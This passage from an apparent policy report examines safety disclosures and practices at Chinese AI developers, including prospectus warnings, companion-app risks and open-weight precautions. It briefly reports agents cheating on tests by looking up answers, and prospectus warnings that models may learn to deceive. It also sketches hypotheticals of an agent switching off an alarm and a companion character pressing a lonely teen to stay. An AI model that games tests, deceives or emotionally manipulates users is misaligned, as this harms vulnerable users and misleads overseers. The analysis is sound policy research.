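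To produce those scores, Moonshot needed people who could identify the hacking material in an enormous dataset, enough computing power to train a second version for comparison, and a manager willing to publish the weaker one. It is not publicly clear who these people were or whether Moonshot has a permanent safety team. A practice that depends on one engineer can end when that engineer leaves, and it is more likely to continue with the next model if a committee with written rules is responsible for it.

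Moonshot may soon have to disclose more. It reportedly hopes to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. If it does, it will publish a prospectus before listing and reports like Z.ai's afterwards.

### What Z.ai and MiniMax told investors

Z.ai and MiniMax both prepared prospectuses for their Hong Kong listings in January 2026. A prospectus, which a company publishes before selling shares to the public, must warn buyers of anything that might damage the business. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* described these filings as a new way to see how major Chinese developers talk about safety.

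The two companies' warnings differ because they have different customers. Z.ai had more than 8,000 institutional customers by mid-2025, and ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* infers that a significant share of its revenue comes from government bodies and state-owned companies. The most prominent risks it warned of were competition, its dependence on other companies' computing power, and new Chinese AI rules that could be costly to follow. Z.ai also installs models on customers' own machines, so a bank, for example, can use its private data without sending it anywhere. But this means Z.ai can't watch for misuse by even some of its paying customers.

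MiniMax sells much more to ordinary people, and its warnings are more alarming. It told investors that its products might contribute to self-harm or suicide, or create emotional dependence, particularly among minors. It added that families had already sued other AI companies over such cases. It also listed fraud, disinformation, privacy breaches and cyberattacks as risks. It warned that advanced models might unexpectedly learn to plan strategically or deceive people, and that competition could make such risks worse.

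Few Chinese companies have acknowledged loss of control so plainly in a document with legal weight. But a company has good reason to mention every conceivable danger in a prospectus, because investors may sue over any it leaves out. The warnings show that MiniMax's lawyers and managers had thought about deceptive models, but not that anyone at the company tests for deception.

MiniMax's warning about open weights is also narrow. The company warned that competitors could use its published models to build rival products, and that somebody might dispute the licences of open-source software it uses. Elsewhere it admitted that it cannot control how people use its models, but it did not connect this to open weights or say what a criminal could do with downloaded weights once the filters were removed.

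Neither company set aside a separate sum for safety in its plans, though for Z.ai this is based only on the main headings. Z.ai intended to spend about 70 per cent of the money from its listing on research and development and 10 per cent each on its model platform, on partnerships and investments, and on general expenses. Safety work could be funded from the research budget, but it would have to compete with the next GLM model for that money.

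### Talkie and Hailuo

The risks a developer has to manage depend largely on the type of product it offers, as MiniMax's products show. MiniMax (2026) reports revenue of $79.0 million for 2025, with more than 70 per cent from outside China. Wallstreetcn's *When the model begins to grow into a platform* (2026) attributes $53.1 million of this, or about two-thirds, to "AI-native products", which include Talkie, an app for conversations with AI characters, and the video generator Hailuo.

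The harm from a companion chatbot usually builds up over time, whereas a chatbot that writes code can do harm with a single answer. Suppose a lonely 15-year-old talks to the same character every night for three months. Each time he says goodnight, the character tells him how much it will miss him, and he stays another half hour. He sees less of his friends and sleeps badly. No single message contains anything forbidden, so a test of 1,000 separate questions would not detect the harm.

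To detect this, MiniMax would have to follow conversations over weeks and measure things like how long users stay, whether they try to leave, and how the character responds. It would also need to know which users are children. These problems involve product design as much as model training, and the usual safety benchmarks barely cover them. A company that earns money from long conversations also has a reason not to investigate them too closely.

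China's rules on human-like services now address some of this, but only for people in China. A teenager using Talkie in Manila or Chicago has to rely on local law, MiniMax's choices and the app stores.

App stores can act quickly. In December 2024 Apple removed a version of Talkie from its store in some countries for about two months. MiniMax said that Apple gave no reason and that, to the best of its knowledge, the app was neither faulty nor illegal. The public never learned what Apple's concern was. Average daily downloads fell by about 16,800, which would be roughly a million over two months. During that time MiniMax changed some of Talkie's features to improve risk management, and Apple offered the updated app from mid-February. Apple got changes within weeks that a regulator might have needed a year to obtain.

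In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California, alleging that its Hailuo app made pictures and videos of their characters. The studios listed about 500 registered works and claimed up to $150,000 for each, so MiniMax estimated the worst case at $75 million, almost as much as it earned in all of 2025. The company has grown since. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million for the first half of 2026. Still, a company facing a possible $75 million bill will understandably give copyright filters priority over tests for biological weapons.

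MiniMax's board structure does not show outsiders who weighs these risks against each other. Its annual report, *2025年度報告* (2026), lists board committees for audit, pay, nominations and corporate governance. None is named for safety, though the corporate governance committee might deal with it. Z.ai's board has a committee for strategy and for environmental, social and governance matters, which is a likely place for AI safety to be discussed.

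MiniMax also joined the Seoul commitments after the 2024 summit but, like Z.ai, does not appear to have published the safety framework they call for.

### StepFun and the companies from other industries

StepFun's models include ones for phones and cars, so the filing standard's rules for on-device models are relevant to its business. Little is public about how it meets them, and because the start-up has no listed shares, outsiders have few documents to read.

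Xiaomi is the best documented of the four companies from other industries, mainly because its engineers' MiMo-V2.6 paper describes cheating by agents. Its corporate reporting is broader and less useful for assessing safety practices. Tech Edition's *Xiaomi details AI, sustainability, and manufacturing progress in 2025 ESG report* gives research spending of 33.1 billion yuan and a research staff of 25,457, and lists data security among the subjects the ESG report covers.

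The cheating that Xiaomi's researchers saw deserves attention because the company wants to connect people, cars and homes in one system. A coding agent that looks up the answer to a test wastes some computing power, but an agent that cheats in a similar way while controlling a car or a front door could do more damage. For instance, it could switch off an alarm because the owner had asked for fewer notifications. Xiaomi compares its agents' stated intentions with their actions, which would be a good test for these products as well.

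Meituan published safety scores for LongCat-Flash-Chat in 2025. The model card includes results for harmful content, crime, misinformation and privacy alongside those for mathematics and coding, and compares them with those of other companies' models. Meituan therefore discloses more than several much better-known developers, although none of the four safety categories covers dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out an attack.

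ChinAI reports that Ant Group tested DeepSeek-R1's reasoning jointly with CAICT, which is the clearest evidence of Ant's testing skill. Ant can presumably review the reasoning records of its own Ling models in the same way, and a comparison of the results for Ling and R1 would be informative. Ant also has an unusually direct interest in agents that obey limits, because a mistake in Alipay can move a customer's money.

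Xiaohongshu has released its dots models with very little public information about their safety. It runs a large social network, so it must have experience removing illegal posts, which would help with the content part of the filing test. There is no good reason to assume this experience extends to frontier risks.

Two of these companies, Meituan and Ant Group, invested in the start-up Z.ai before its listing, and Meituan held about 4 per cent of it. They could learn from Z.ai's safety work or ask for more of it, but investors also profit when a model comes out early.

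### Do small companies disclose less?

SemiAnalysis reportedly found in its count that smaller companies published safety results for a larger share of their models than larger companies did. The opposite would have made sense, because a start-up short of money and computing power might put all its resources into the next model, while Alibaba or Tencent can pay people to write reports.

The finding is weaker than it sounds because SemiAnalysis counted every version of a model separately, which lowers the rate for companies that release many versions, as Alibaba does with Qwen.

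Comparing the five prominent launches between July and November 2026 avoids this problem, since each was a main model. Moonshot and Z.ai made three of them and published cyber scores for two. Tencent and Alibaba made the other two and published no safety scores at launch. The emerging developers again did better, but five launches by four companies are a very small sample. A longer comparison would include DeepSeek's detailed evaluation of R1, which would weaken this result.

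In its index, the Future of Life Institute called Z.ai "more transparent than its Chinese peers" but gave Z.ai and Alibaba the same D for information sharing.

The assumption that small companies disclose less is wrong for Moonshot and Z.ai but may well be right for StepFun. An average for all eight emerging developers would hide this difference. Anyone choosing a model would do better to look at the individual developer than at its size.

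### Size, open weights and foreign exposure

Some safety work costs the same whatever the developer's size, so it takes a smaller share of a larger developer's budget. If a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations cost $2 million for each model, that would have been 2.5 per cent of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, but only about 0.04 per cent of Xiaomi's research budget. Yet cost does not seem to be the main obstacle to publishing such tests, because Z.ai published cyber scores for GLM-5.3 with about a tenth of Xiaomi's research spending, and there are no comparable figures for Xiaomi's MiMo.

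Small companies can also get help from outside organizations, as Z.ai did from a security firm and a Tsinghua laboratory for its vulnerability ledger. Large companies can more easily give up a product feature, as ByteDance did with Doubao's user-made characters.

Dependence on open weights explains somewhat more. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all win customers by publishing their models, and all three have taken visible precautions with the weights. Moonshot removed hacking material, Z.ai delayed a release and DeepSeek wrote conditions for publication. A company whose reputation rests on downloadable models has a lot to lose if one becomes known as a tool for criminals. Outside evaluators can also easily test the models without asking, which gives the company a reason to report problems before they do. ByteDance keeps its flagship models on its own servers, so it faces less of this pressure.

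The explanation has exceptions. Tencent earns its money from games and advertising, yet it excluded hacking material from Hy4. Xiaohongshu publishes weights but has not shown any similar precaution. The pressure also may not last. Meinhardt and colleagues consider it uncertain whether companies can turn the popularity of open models into lasting business. If they can't, more of them may follow Alibaba and keep their best models closed.

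Foreign investors and regulators seem to affect what companies publish about their organisation more than what they publish about their models. Z.ai's account of its committees and MiniMax's warnings about suicide and deception both come from documents prepared for Hong Kong listings. But Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have had foreign shareholders for years without publishing a risk policy, while DeepSeek, which has published one, is privately held. According to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept full voting control after leading a 50 billion yuan funding round in 2026, in which major institutional investors, including the Chinese government, invested 30 billion. Chinese state investors might have asked for a policy, but foreign shareholders are very unlikely to have been the cause.

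American regulators have less influence over a company they have already punished. The US Commerce Department imposed restrictions on Z.ai in 2025 over national security concerns, making it harder for the company to buy advanced chips (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Z.ai still answered an American institute's safety survey and delayed GLM-5.3 afterwards, but neither step looks like a response to the restrictions. Both Z.ai and MiniMax are also preparing to list shares in mainland China, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026), so their next detailed disclosures may be for Chinese regulators and investors.

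Foreign pressure has worked best on MiniMax, where it came from an app store and directly threatened sales. The dispute with Apple led to changes in a companion app, and the studios' lawsuit gave MiniMax a strong reason to block famous characters. Neither case concerned loss of control or biological weapons, and no foreign customer, court or app store has yet made a Chinese developer lose money over those risks.

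A model's ability may predict a developer's precautions better than any of the three. Moonshot and Z.ai took their most visible precautions with models that were unusually good at hacking. This would also explain the many blanks for StepFun, Xiaohongshu and Ant Group, whose models have attracted less attention from evaluators. If one of these companies released a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro and published the weights the same day without any tests, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.
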